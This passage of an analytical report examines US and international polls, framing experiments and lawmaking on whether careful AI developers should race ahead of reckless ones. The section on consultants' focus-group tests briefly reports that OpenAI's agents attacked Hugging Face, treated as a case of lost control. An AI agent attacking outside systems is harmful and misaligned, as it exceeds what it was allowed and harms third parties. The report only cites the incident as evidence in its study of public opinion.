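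A politician who wants to act on these polls should look at what each question made people choose between:

| Poll | What people chose between | Result | What a politician can fairly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | Degrees of importance of a US lead | 43% extremely or very important | Many voters would regret losing the lead, but they didn't say what they would give up to keep it |
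| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | Too little, too much or the right amount of regulation | 68% too little | Most voters would welcome more regulation, of some unspecified kind |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Safety rules with slower AI, or faster AI with fewer rules | 80% to 9% for the rules | Most voters would accept some delay, but perhaps not a long one |
| TIME, 2024 | Restricting powerful AI everywhere, or outpacing China | 50% to 23% for restrictions | More voters want to use a lead to restrain everyone than to dominate |
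| Swartz, 2026 | Stricter rules, or protecting the lead over China | A majority for stricter rules | Most voters would risk the lead for regulation, which is less drastic than a pause |

None of these five questions distinguished between a unilateral pause and a coordinated one, so respondents who would support a treaty with China but not a pause by the United States alone had no way to say so.

### Which developers people trust

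The careful-first argument can win public support for a particular company only if people know which company is supposed to be careful, and many have never heard of the candidates. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, asked 2,187 registered voters in March 2026 which companies they had heard of. OpenAI was familiar to 74%, Anthropic to 47% and xAI to 15%. (Only 1.8% claimed to have heard of Moros, which doesn't exist.)

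Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) listed products along with their makers, and 51% recognised "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)". The samples differ, but most of the increase from 15% probably comes from adding the names of Grok and Musk. Claude, listed with Anthropic's name, also reached 51%.

People who know Anthropic tend to think well of it. Axios (2026) reports that it came 15th in the Harris ranking of the reputations of America's 100 most visible companies, while OpenAI came 68th. Republicans and Democrats scored Anthropic within a point of each other. Republicans scored OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did, up from a gap of 1 point in 2024. The Harris Poll (2026) explains that each company's score comes only from people who said they were very or somewhat familiar with it. The score combines six aspects of reputation and does not measure safety.

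Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) gives a better idea of what people have in mind. In the spring, 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to open questions. Most had little to say about particular companies because they didn't know enough to tell them apart. Several praised Anthropic for its stance on military and surveillance uses. The Harris interviews, from mid-February to early March, also took place around the time of Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. So some people regard Anthropic as the careful company, but at least partly because of whom it refused to serve, which is little evidence about whether it could keep control of a superintelligence.

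Trust in the AI industry is low. Gallup (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of the 2023 AIMS results, reports that 23% trusted AI companies to put safety over profits and 27% trusted the creators of an AI to keep control of it. A reputation for caution may not be the only way to gain trust. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that seven of ten leading AI brands had lost net trust in a year, and that only Google's Gemini was rising consistently.

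The Slingshot interviewers also quoted Musk's warning that AI is a greater danger than nuclear warheads and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. Many took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust him to manage it, and several pointed out unprompted that he was building the technology he warned about. Opinions about Musk are unusually strong, so people might trust other executives more. Still, an executive can evidently convince people that AI is dangerous without convincing them that he should build it.

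### Views outside the United States

People in other countries often see the race differently from Americans, and polls of Americans can also produce different results. The South China Morning Post's *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026) describes a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the London consultancy Public First. Respondents in 11 of the countries saw China as the leader, and in Britain, Canada and France at least 40% said it was outpacing the United States.

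They trusted Chinese models less. The Next Web reports that people trusted models from their own country first. This suggests that "the careful side should win" would mean a different side to people in each country.

The same survey's American results differ widely from those Pew Research Center got in the same month. According to Futurism, 51% of Americans said the United States was leading, 24% said China and 25% didn't know. In Pew's poll, 12% said the United States and 36% said China. Pew also let people say the two were about equal, and 18% did. Even if all of them had named the United States instead, that would explain less than half of the gap between 12% and 51%. The rest must come from the samples, the way each pollster put the question, or both, so a single poll may not be a reliable guide to whether Americans think they are winning.

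Trust in governments, which would have to enforce any pause, also varies. In a 25-country survey that Futurism reported, a median of 55% of adults had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI, but only 44% of Americans did. Canadians, Germans and the Dutch were much more trusting. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds the most trust in Southeast Asia, where people are also the most optimistic about AI.

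### Worry, distrust and support for slowing down

The 2023 AIMS survey is the most detailed source on whether people who fear AI also want to slow it down. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed the answers of 1,099 American adults from May to July of that year. People rated how far they agreed with various statements, from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the ratings into scores:

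- Perceived risk combined four statements, that AI was likely to cause human extinction and that it might harm the respondent, other Americans and future generations.
- Support for slowing down combined statements about public campaigns and government regulation that slow AI development.
- Support for bans combined statements about banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

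Average support was 4.8 for slowing AI down and 4.7 for bans, somewhat above the midpoint of 4. Average agreement that AI was likely to cause extinction was lower, at 3.9, so many people must have had other reasons to support a ban.

The researchers then estimated how each attitude predicts support, holding constant the other attitudes and age, sex, education, politics and several other characteristics. Perceived risk was the strongest predictor. If two people were alike on everything else in the analysis, but one scored 1.6 points higher on perceived risk (one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average), that person's support would be about 0.8 points higher for slowing down and almost 1 point higher for bans.

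Distrust had smaller effects. People who trusted AI companies were a little less likely to support slowing down, but their trust made no significant difference to support for bans once the researchers controlled for perceived risk. People who trusted AI technology tended to support both measures less.

Trust in government was associated with more support for both, but this finding is fragile. Two of the three questions behind the trust score were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which isn't the same as trusting them to do it well. When asked directly about trust, people who trusted governments more were less likely to support slowing down, before adjusting for other attitudes. People who trust governments also tend to trust companies, and trust in companies was associated with less support.

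The link between worry and support for bans may come partly from how the statements were worded. Agreeing with a statement always indicated more worry or more support for bans, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would score high on both. Bullock and colleagues also used an existing survey and had not registered their hypotheses in advance. Their analysis uses only the 2023 answers, and opinions may have changed since then. Sentience Institute's *AIMS survey 2024* covers a newer round, with 1,099 people from one panel and 1,510 from another in November and December 2024.

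The survey also did not cover the race between developers. Respondents said whether they wanted AI to slow down, but not whether they would still want that if China or a careless company kept going. Two of the three statements about bans specified a global ban. Someone could be very worried, agree with every statement and still want the careful developers to continue if the rest of the world did not stop.

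### What a correlation leaves open

Worry could lead people to support slowing down, or supporting a slowdown could lead them to worry. The direction of cause is also unclear for the link between the race story and opposition to a pause. Another factor, such as a general distrust of new technology, may also lead to both worry and support for slowing down.

A third factor, such as party, can make the race story seem persuasive when it isn't. In a hypothetical group of 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats, 80 of the Republicans and 20 of the Democrats have heard the story, and it has had no effect on any of them. As in the June survey, 54% of the Republicans and 34% of the Democrats think American leadership is very important, whether or not they have heard the story. Among the people who have heard it, 50% then think leadership is very important, compared with 38% of those who haven't. The story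 seems to have persuaded 12% of its audience, but the difference comes entirely from party.

Researchers can correct for this by comparing Republicans with Republicans and Democrats with Democrats, but only if they recorded each respondent's party. RAND adjusted its comparison of people familiar and unfamiliar with AI for sex, education and age, but not for party, which could still account for some of the result. Nobody can adjust for every difference between people who follow AI news and people who don't.

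Asking the same people twice comes closer to testing whether the race argument changes minds. In a 2024 poll, America's New Majority Project asked people which AI policies they preferred, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and then repeated the question. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, though 50% still preferred limits. The prompt may well have changed some minds, but people may also have guessed the pollster's purpose or given the question more thought the second time. To find out, the pollster would have needed a randomly chosen second group who answered twice without hearing about China in between.

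## What experiments show about changing people's views

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, so the groups should be alike in party, age and everything else before reading. If their answers afterwards differ by more than chance would explain, the messages caused the difference.

Researchers have run several experiments on what changes people's opinions about AI, but a limited search found none that varied whether a developer was careful or reckless, or whether it said it must build AI first. Unless the search missed one, nobody has tested whether the argument that a careful developer should build AI first changes how people judge the risks of AI or which policies they support. The closest experiment, from 2018, was about a race between countries.

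### Arguments about an arms race

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted through the polling firm YouGov in June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe worked at the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the Oxford institute that had issued the 2013 model of a race. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for the research. They registered their analysis in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

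Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. Chance then put each person in one of four groups:

- The control group (510 people) read nothing more.
- The nationalism group (505) read that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a senior security official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
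- The war-risk group (493) read that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control, which could lead to catastrophic accidents involving nuclear weapons. Elon Musk warned that competition for AI superiority was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity group (492) read the same warning about accidents, but with Stephen Hawking in place of Musk. Hawking said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, and also that researchers could create it for the good of the world.

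Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

| Group | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
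|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalism | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the war-risk message had a statistically significant effect, and only on views on military investment. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on this experiment, says that the message reduced agreement by 27%. But the share of people who agreed fell by only 3 percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose by 6. The 27% is probably the proportional fall in the average score on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Calculated from the published answers of people who gave an opinion, that average was about 0.62 in the control group and 0.43 in the war-risk group.

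Even this effect may be partly due to chance. The researchers tested three messages on two statements, making six comparisons. If none of the messages had any effect, there would still be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison would look significant at the usual 5% level. The war-risk and common-humanity groups read the same warning about accidents, but only one of them changed its mind about military spending. Either Musk's words mattered more than the warning, or Hawking's note of hope cancelled out the warning, or the difference was due to chance.

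People who wanted to arm against China were hardly more likely than others to oppose cooperating with it. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, and in the war-risk group it was −0.12. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people who want to warn the public about an arms race have to explain that investing in military AI makes cooperation with China less likely. They suggested trying longer messages, such as newspaper opinion pieces or videos.

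This is a sensible suggestion, but the experiment doesn't show that it would work. Both statements already mentioned a downside, and many people still agreed with both. That may have been reasonable, since the United States and the Soviet Union kept building weapons while negotiating the SALT agreements, and some people think a country negotiates better when it is well armed.

A more basic limit of the experiment as evidence about race framing is that the control group also read about an arms race. Zhang and Dafoe compared different arguments about a race, so their results can't show what happens when people hear about a race for the first time, or hear about AI without one. The groups were also fairly small. With about 500 people in each, an experiment can reliably detect a change of nine percentage points in the share of people who agree with something, but will usually miss a change of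 three. The nationalism message may therefore have had an effect too small to detect.

The survey also took place more than four years before ChatGPT came out, and it gave OpenAI as an example of a non-profit organisation. A limited search found no replication, although the experiment would be cheap to repeat and the race with China is now a much more familiar subject.

### Good news and bad news about AI

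Newer experiments test whether people respond to the benefits or dangers of AI. They show how closely opinions about risk and opinions about policy move together, though they don't mention careful and reckless developers.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 experiment, tested one-sentence messages about AI and found that they had little effect on support for developing it. Support was 58% among people who read no message, 59% among those who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and 55% among those who read that it could end humanity. Showing some people pictures of menacing AIs from films made no difference.

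Longer texts seem to have more effect. In May 2024, another group of American researchers used mock news articles of just over 400 words. One described how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education, and the other how it could damage them. A control group read only a short definition of AI. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

The frightening article lowered people's expectations of how AI would affect these areas and their quality of life by 0.80 points, and the hopeful one raised them by 0.40. The articles had less effect on opinions of regulation. The frightening one raised the importance people placed on federal regulation by 0.21 points, about a quarter as much as it changed their expectations of AI, and the hopeful one had no significant effect.

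The comparison with the control group is flawed because the survey removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The control group ended up with 1,330 people and the other two with 829 and 877. People patient enough to read an article may differ from everyone else, so the groups no longer differed by chance alone. Comparing the two articles with each other is safer because the survey removed impatient readers from both groups.

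Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, offer some evidence that good news can also reduce support for regulation. They showed 2,142 Americans either nothing or a short text about AI and the environment. The positive version described how AI could save energy, especially in buildings, and the negative version how much electricity AI uses. Some people read that the information came from a scientist, and others from a journalist.

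Both texts strongly affected what people thought AI would do to the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive text raised the average by 21 points and the negative text lowered it by 29. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, which averaged 42 in the control group, changed much less. It rose by 5 points after the negative text and fell by 4 after the positive one.

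The fall of 4 points was not statistically significant. The positive text had a significant effect on support for regulation only when it came from a journalist (a fall of 6 points), and only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which ignores changes opposite to the predicted direction. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a result at least this large if the text had no effect, was 3.4%. In an ordinary two-sided test it would be about 6.8%, just over the usual limit of 5%. Positive framing can probably lower support for regulation a little, but this is weak evidence for it.

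The positive text had a much clearer effect on support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling, which rose 15 points, possibly because the subsidy was closely related to what people had just read. Similarly, an article about a careful AI company might increase support for subsidizing that company more than it reduces support for a law restricting the whole industry.

Two other findings bear indirectly on the careful-first argument. The message had almost the same effect whether it came from a scientist or a journalist. This is a small reason to doubt that the race story would be much more persuasive from a careful company than from a careless one, although scientists and journalists, unlike companies, aren't selling AI. Also, people who read that AI could save energy in buildings became more willing to pay for a chatbot. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people group very different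 technologies together as "AI". If they group developers together too, a careless company's accident could damage a careful company's reputation.

### Extinction and present harms

Some critics of the debate over superintelligence think that warnings of human extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. If they are right, the careful-first argument distracts even people who never accept it, because hearing it makes them think about a future catastrophe.

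*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, who came from the United States and Britain according to DIZH, a research programme in Zurich. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction, and kept worrying about immediate harms after seeing the catastrophic headlines. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

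The result is more convincing because the researchers were not obviously hoping for it. The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* criticizes Emma Hoes for calling fears of extinction "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, and concludes that any bias she had probably worked against the result.

But the experiments measured what people worry about, and legislative time is more limited than worry. A committee that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend that month on biased hiring software, even if many voters care about both. Hoes and Gilardi also tested warnings of catastrophe, not talk of a race. A person can easily worry about bias and extinction together, but the race story is a different kind of message because in it, caution about one danger may cause another.

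### A politician's speech and a real petition

The largest of these experiments measured what people did as well as what they said. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, with funding from the Italian province of Bolzano.

Some participants read nothing, and the rest read one of three statements by an invented politician about automation and AI. The optimistic politician expected higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to keep the country at the cutting edge. The pessimistic one expected fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one said the future was uncertain and promised to do both. Those who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

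The researchers then asked participants whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. They also offered three Change.org petitions with messages similar to the three statements, and participants could say they would sign one or none.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
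| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

The balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to say they would sign a petition. Campaigners who looked only at polls on intervention would have missed this loss of active supporters. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians in these countries had said so little about AI. A party gains little by raising a subject if that makes voters less willing to act.

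The statements also tended to soften people's existing views. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about jobs mostly among people who started out optimistic. This suggests that many people's opinions about AI were still easy to change in late 2024, at least for a few minutes. They might also respond to the race story.

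The optimistic politician's promise to stay at the cutting edge somewhat resembles race framing, but the researchers tested it only together with predictions about jobs.

### Message tests by campaigners and consultants

Organisations that want to influence opinion often test messages on small groups first. These tests are weaker evidence than the experiments above, because the organisers usually select the participants and don't randomly assign the messages they hear. The tests can reveal a confusing phrase or an unexpected objection, but not how many voters share the objection or how much a message would change a national poll.

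Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and mid-August 2026. In a dial test, participants listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. The groups consisted of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the consultants replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like guesswork in July now seemed plausible to them.

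In these groups, an account of a developer losing control was more persuasive than the heads of three developers saying that it might happen. This result is awkward for companies that hope to earn trust by warning about AI. The Slingshot interviews suggest the same problem, since many participants believed Musk's warning but did not trust him to manage the danger.

However, the consultants changed several things at once, any of which could have helped. In the second round they also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, said instead that it is dehumanising, and admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. Engagious does not report the number of participants or name a sponsor. The sponsor matters because the main conclusion is that there is a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", and the consultants also wrote the opposing script. They reported that this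 script contained many weak arguments, so a stronger one might have been more persuasive.

Two of their observations are still worth following up. In the first round, people supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Some conservative men feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They distinguished between unilateral and coordinated restraint, a distinction missing from the large polls, but a handful of men in a focus group can't show how common this view is.

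Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about warnings of catastrophe in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action, whereas concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wanted to help people mobilise the public, so they looked for the most effective message rather than measuring public opinion. They published in November 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face gave campaigners a real incident to describe. The two tests are compatible if people ignore abstract warnings of catastrophe but take them seriously once something similar has happened.

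The FrameWorks Institute, which advises campaigners on how to communicate, has done the most elaborate message testing. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes 100 short interviews, half in December 2022 and half in August 2024, and six group discussions with a total of 36 people. Experts and the institute's project partners commented on the messages beforehand. In the first round of interviews, people heard metaphors for how AI can magnify bias, such as an amplifier that turns up the volume until the sound distorts.

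The institute also gave 250 people one of five short definitions of AI, and asked them the same nine questions before and after they read it. They did better the second time, and the institute concluded that a definition alone was enough to help people understand AI. But no group answered the questions twice without reading a definition, so people may have done better simply because they had seen the questions before.

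The FrameWorks Institute later ran three randomised survey experiments with 7,867 people between July 2022 and March 2023. These deserve more weight than its interviews, but the institute compared many messages on many questions, so a few results may look significant only by luck. It now advises campaigners to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm. That advice would rule out most versions of the argument that careful developers should build AI before reckless ones do, but the experiments only tested messages about bias in AI, not about who should build it.

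### What a direct test would need

The careful-first argument would not be hard to test. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of four articles about an invented company that is about to train a very powerful AI. Each article would describe the company as either unusually careful or unusually careless, and would either include or omit the company's claim that it had to go first because somebody else would build the AI anyway. A fifth group would read about the technology without any mention of a company or race. The 2018 experiment had no such group.

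Afterwards, everyone would estimate the danger and say whether they supported a pause by this company alone and a pause by all companies together. The answers could distinguish several explanations:

- If the statement about going first reduces support for a unilateral pause only when the company is careful, people are reasoning as the careful-first argument expects.
- If it reduces support just as much when the company is careless, the idea that AI is inevitable is doing the work, and the company's character hardly matters.
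- If the careful company makes people less worried whether or not it mentions a race, they are responding to reassurance.
- If support for a coordinated pause falls as well, the story is making people reject even the policy that many of its supporters prefer.

Reliably detecting a change of five percentage points would take about 1,600 people per group, or 8,000 in total. Battiston and colleagues recruited more than that, as did Hoes and Gilardi.

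Researchers could also use a conjoint experiment, in which people judge packages of features that vary at random. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method to study preferences for AI rules in seven countries, including the United States, China and India. On average, people preferred rules that put safety before innovation, gave authority to governments instead of private bodies, and were international instead of national. A similar experiment could vary the developer's safety record, the length of its lead and whether its rivals also pause. Since people preferred international rules, a coordinated pause would probably be more popular than a unilateral one, but this experiment tested views on regulation in general.

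There is only indirect evidence about how much a reputation for caution would help. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked people how much they trusted various organisations to develop AI in the public interest. Technology companies and non-profits such as OpenAI had the same average score (1.44), a little below the American military and university researchers (both 1.56). Most people had probably never heard of OpenAI, so this shows only that the word "non-profit" was not enough to earn more trust than technology companies received.

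*Governing Artificial Intelligence* also finds that people who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, while trust in technology firms had no significant association with support for regulation. If the finding about trust holds for particular companies, people could come to trust a careful developer and still want strict rules for it. But these are correlations, so, like the polls, they don't show what changes people's views.

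### Repetition, replies and votes

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of the message, but Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed, which gave people other things to think about. The second survey was also too small to rule out a modest lasting effect. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 750 people, and the researchers would probably have missed an effect half the size of the pessimistic statement's original one.

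Battiston and colleagues cite earlier research in which the effects of messages that only remind people of a subject faded faster than the effects of messages that give them new information. The race story reminds most Americans of a rival they already know about, but it may be news to them that a small lead in AI could become permanent. Zhang and Dafoe cited a 2018 study that found newspaper opinion pieces had long-lasting effects, so a well-argued essay may work better than a slogan.

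Experiments that test a single message may also miss the effect of years of repetition. American participants, including those in the control group, have probably heard many times that their country must beat China, so the experiment measures only the effect of hearing it once more. If that effect is zero, the story may be unpersuasive, or it may already have persuaded everyone it could. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to find people who haven't heard the story or test a version that is new to everyone.

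Outside an experiment, people also hear opposing arguments. A voter who hears that a careful company must win the race may also hear that there is no race, or that a treaty would be safer. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) accounted for this in *Artists or art thieves?*, an experiment on AI image generators with 1,035 American participants. Some read tweets that called the images real art, some read tweets about artists' objections, and others read competing interpretations. An experiment on race framing should also include a group that reads competing interpretations.

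The balanced statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, which combined the hopeful and gloomy arguments, gives some idea of how people might respond to the race story. Its effect on the demand for intervention was closer to that of the gloomy statement. In the experiments with news articles and environmental texts, bad news also changed people's opinions of AI more than good news did. The race story contains two pieces of bad news, that AI is dangerous and that somebody worse might build it. Whether people want to slow down or speed up could depend on which one they remember.

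Finally, surveys can overstate how many people will act. In the petition experiment, about 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did. The gap may exaggerate people's indifference, because the link to the petition came at the end of the survey and signatures on the website were public. The researchers also couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so they don't know whether any statement affected how many people signed.

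An opinion has to be even stronger to change someone's vote, because candidates differ on many issues. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Borwein and others, in which the threat of automation and AI did not win support for candidates who promised to protect workers the way the threat of jobs moving abroad did. There seems to be no equivalent study on safety or the race with China. Politicians know that someone who tells a pollster AI should slow down may still vote on prices or immigration.

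## How the story has been used in lawmaking

Politicians can use the race story whether or not it has persuaded any voters. A speech about beating China is weak evidence that the race determined the speaker's position, because a politician who had already decided for other reasons would also use the best argument available. Better evidence comes from what the same politician does when beating China would mean giving up something else.

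### Against state rules

The longest-running American example is the fight over preemption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and many technology companies would prefer a single national rule. In 2025 some Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, arguing in part that state rules would help China catch up. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the moratorium from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

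President Trump then acted without Congress. In a November 2025 post quoted by WLF (2026), the blog of a free-market legal group, he demanded "one Federal Standard" on AI instead of 50 sets of state rules and warned that China would otherwise easily catch up. On December 11 he signed Executive Order 14365, which described the country as racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

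A draft leaked in November gave other reasons. In passages quoted in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, Trump called California's SB 53 "complex and burdensome" and dismissed the catastrophic risk behind it as "purely speculative". He blamed such laws on people pursuing a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Tech Policy Press' *White House circulates draft executive order targeting state AI laws* adds that the task force resembled an idea in a recent policy document from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

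These objections to state laws would apply even if China had no AI industry. They suggest that the race was one of several reasons for Trump's action in December, and perhaps not a necessary one, but they come from a draft and don't prove his motives. Correspondence between the White House and investors would provide more evidence, as would any official estimate of how much the state laws slowed American developers.

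In Utah, HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have applied to developers that use an enormous amount of computing power, more than 10²⁶ calculations, to train a model. The largest developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. It is hard to see how these rules could have lost the United States a lead over China. The White House still wrote to the state Senate's majority leader on February 12, 2026, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

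The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The letter probably changed the result, but it is much less clear that the story of the AI race did. Only the senators know whether they were thinking of China, federal money or a quarrel with a president from their own party. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a June primary, 69.5% to 30.5%. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to bring the bill back.

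After xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, the state gave in before any court ordered it to. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that mainly requires notices. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law drops many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

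The push in Congress to preempt state laws weakened in November. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on July 23, would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Democrats won both houses on November 3. On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum and let stronger state laws stand. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The argument about China had not changed since July, but the summer's incidents had alarmed people, and Democrats were about to take control of Congress.

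The industry has reasons for preemption that have little to do with China. Using its own assumptions, CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, nearly all of it in tax revenue from faster AI adoption. When the White House published a plan for a national standard in March, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, praised it for showing "the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership". In Keith's account of a panel on December 1, Schruers argued instead that conflicting state requirements are costly for small businesses. That argument doesn't depend on foreign competition, so he would presumably want a single set of rules even without it.

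Trump's refusals to slow down the companies themselves are somewhat better evidence of the race's influence, because a real slowdown might reduce the United States' lead. In late September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that he dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces". Yet in June his own government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, which it would hardly have done to one of the country's leading developers if it thought any delay was unacceptable.

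### Against China's chips

Race language can also support strict rules, provided they apply to the rival. The main example is export controls on advanced chips. In his second essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei endorses three bills that would tighten these controls: the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

But in December 2025, the month Trump signed the order against state AI laws, his administration relaxed the controls. Lau and colleagues report that it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. Nvidia and AMD had not delivered any of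 these chips by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

A government whose main concern was staying ahead of China would worry more about selling it 880,000 chips than about California's safety paperwork. One can defend both decisions with Nvidia's argument that America wins when the world depends on American technology. But if the race can justify both selling chips and withholding them, it doesn't explain why the administration chose to sell, and Huang's lobbying is a better explanation.

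In November 2026 the politics of chip restrictions changed because of a scandal involving Huang, not a new argument about AI. The New York Times reported that US officials believed a woman close to him was a Chinese intelligence asset. He then acknowledged an affair with her and resigned, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the directors. Members of both parties then pushed to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The current version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and prevent Chinese companies from using them remotely. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both support adding chip restrictions, but lawmakers were still circulating drafts at the start of December.

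On November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer already accused of helping restricted chips reach China.

The race with China had given lawmakers a reason to want controls for years, but they seem to have acted when they did because of the scandal. The department's licensing files could show what role the race played in the earlier approvals, if officials wrote down how each sale would affect Chinese AI. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman released some of these records on November 19, so this question may be answered. Huang may not help much, because he mostly did not know or recall things when he testified to Congress in early December, according to Mowshowitz's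 summary of reports.

### Asking for restraint together

Developers have also cited the race when asking for limits on themselves, because none of them wants to slow down alone. In the University of Chicago model, even selfish companies can want common rules, so asking for such rules does not by itself show unusual virtue.

"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' petition of July 2026 that Amodei also signed, asked for government help with controlling the pace of development. The FRONTIER Act appeared the same month, but the petition can't have caused it, because Obernolte and Trahan had already circulated a draft in June. The petition may have made later proposals easier to discuss. Showing a larger effect would require finding a lawmaker who changed position afterwards and gave the petition as the reason.

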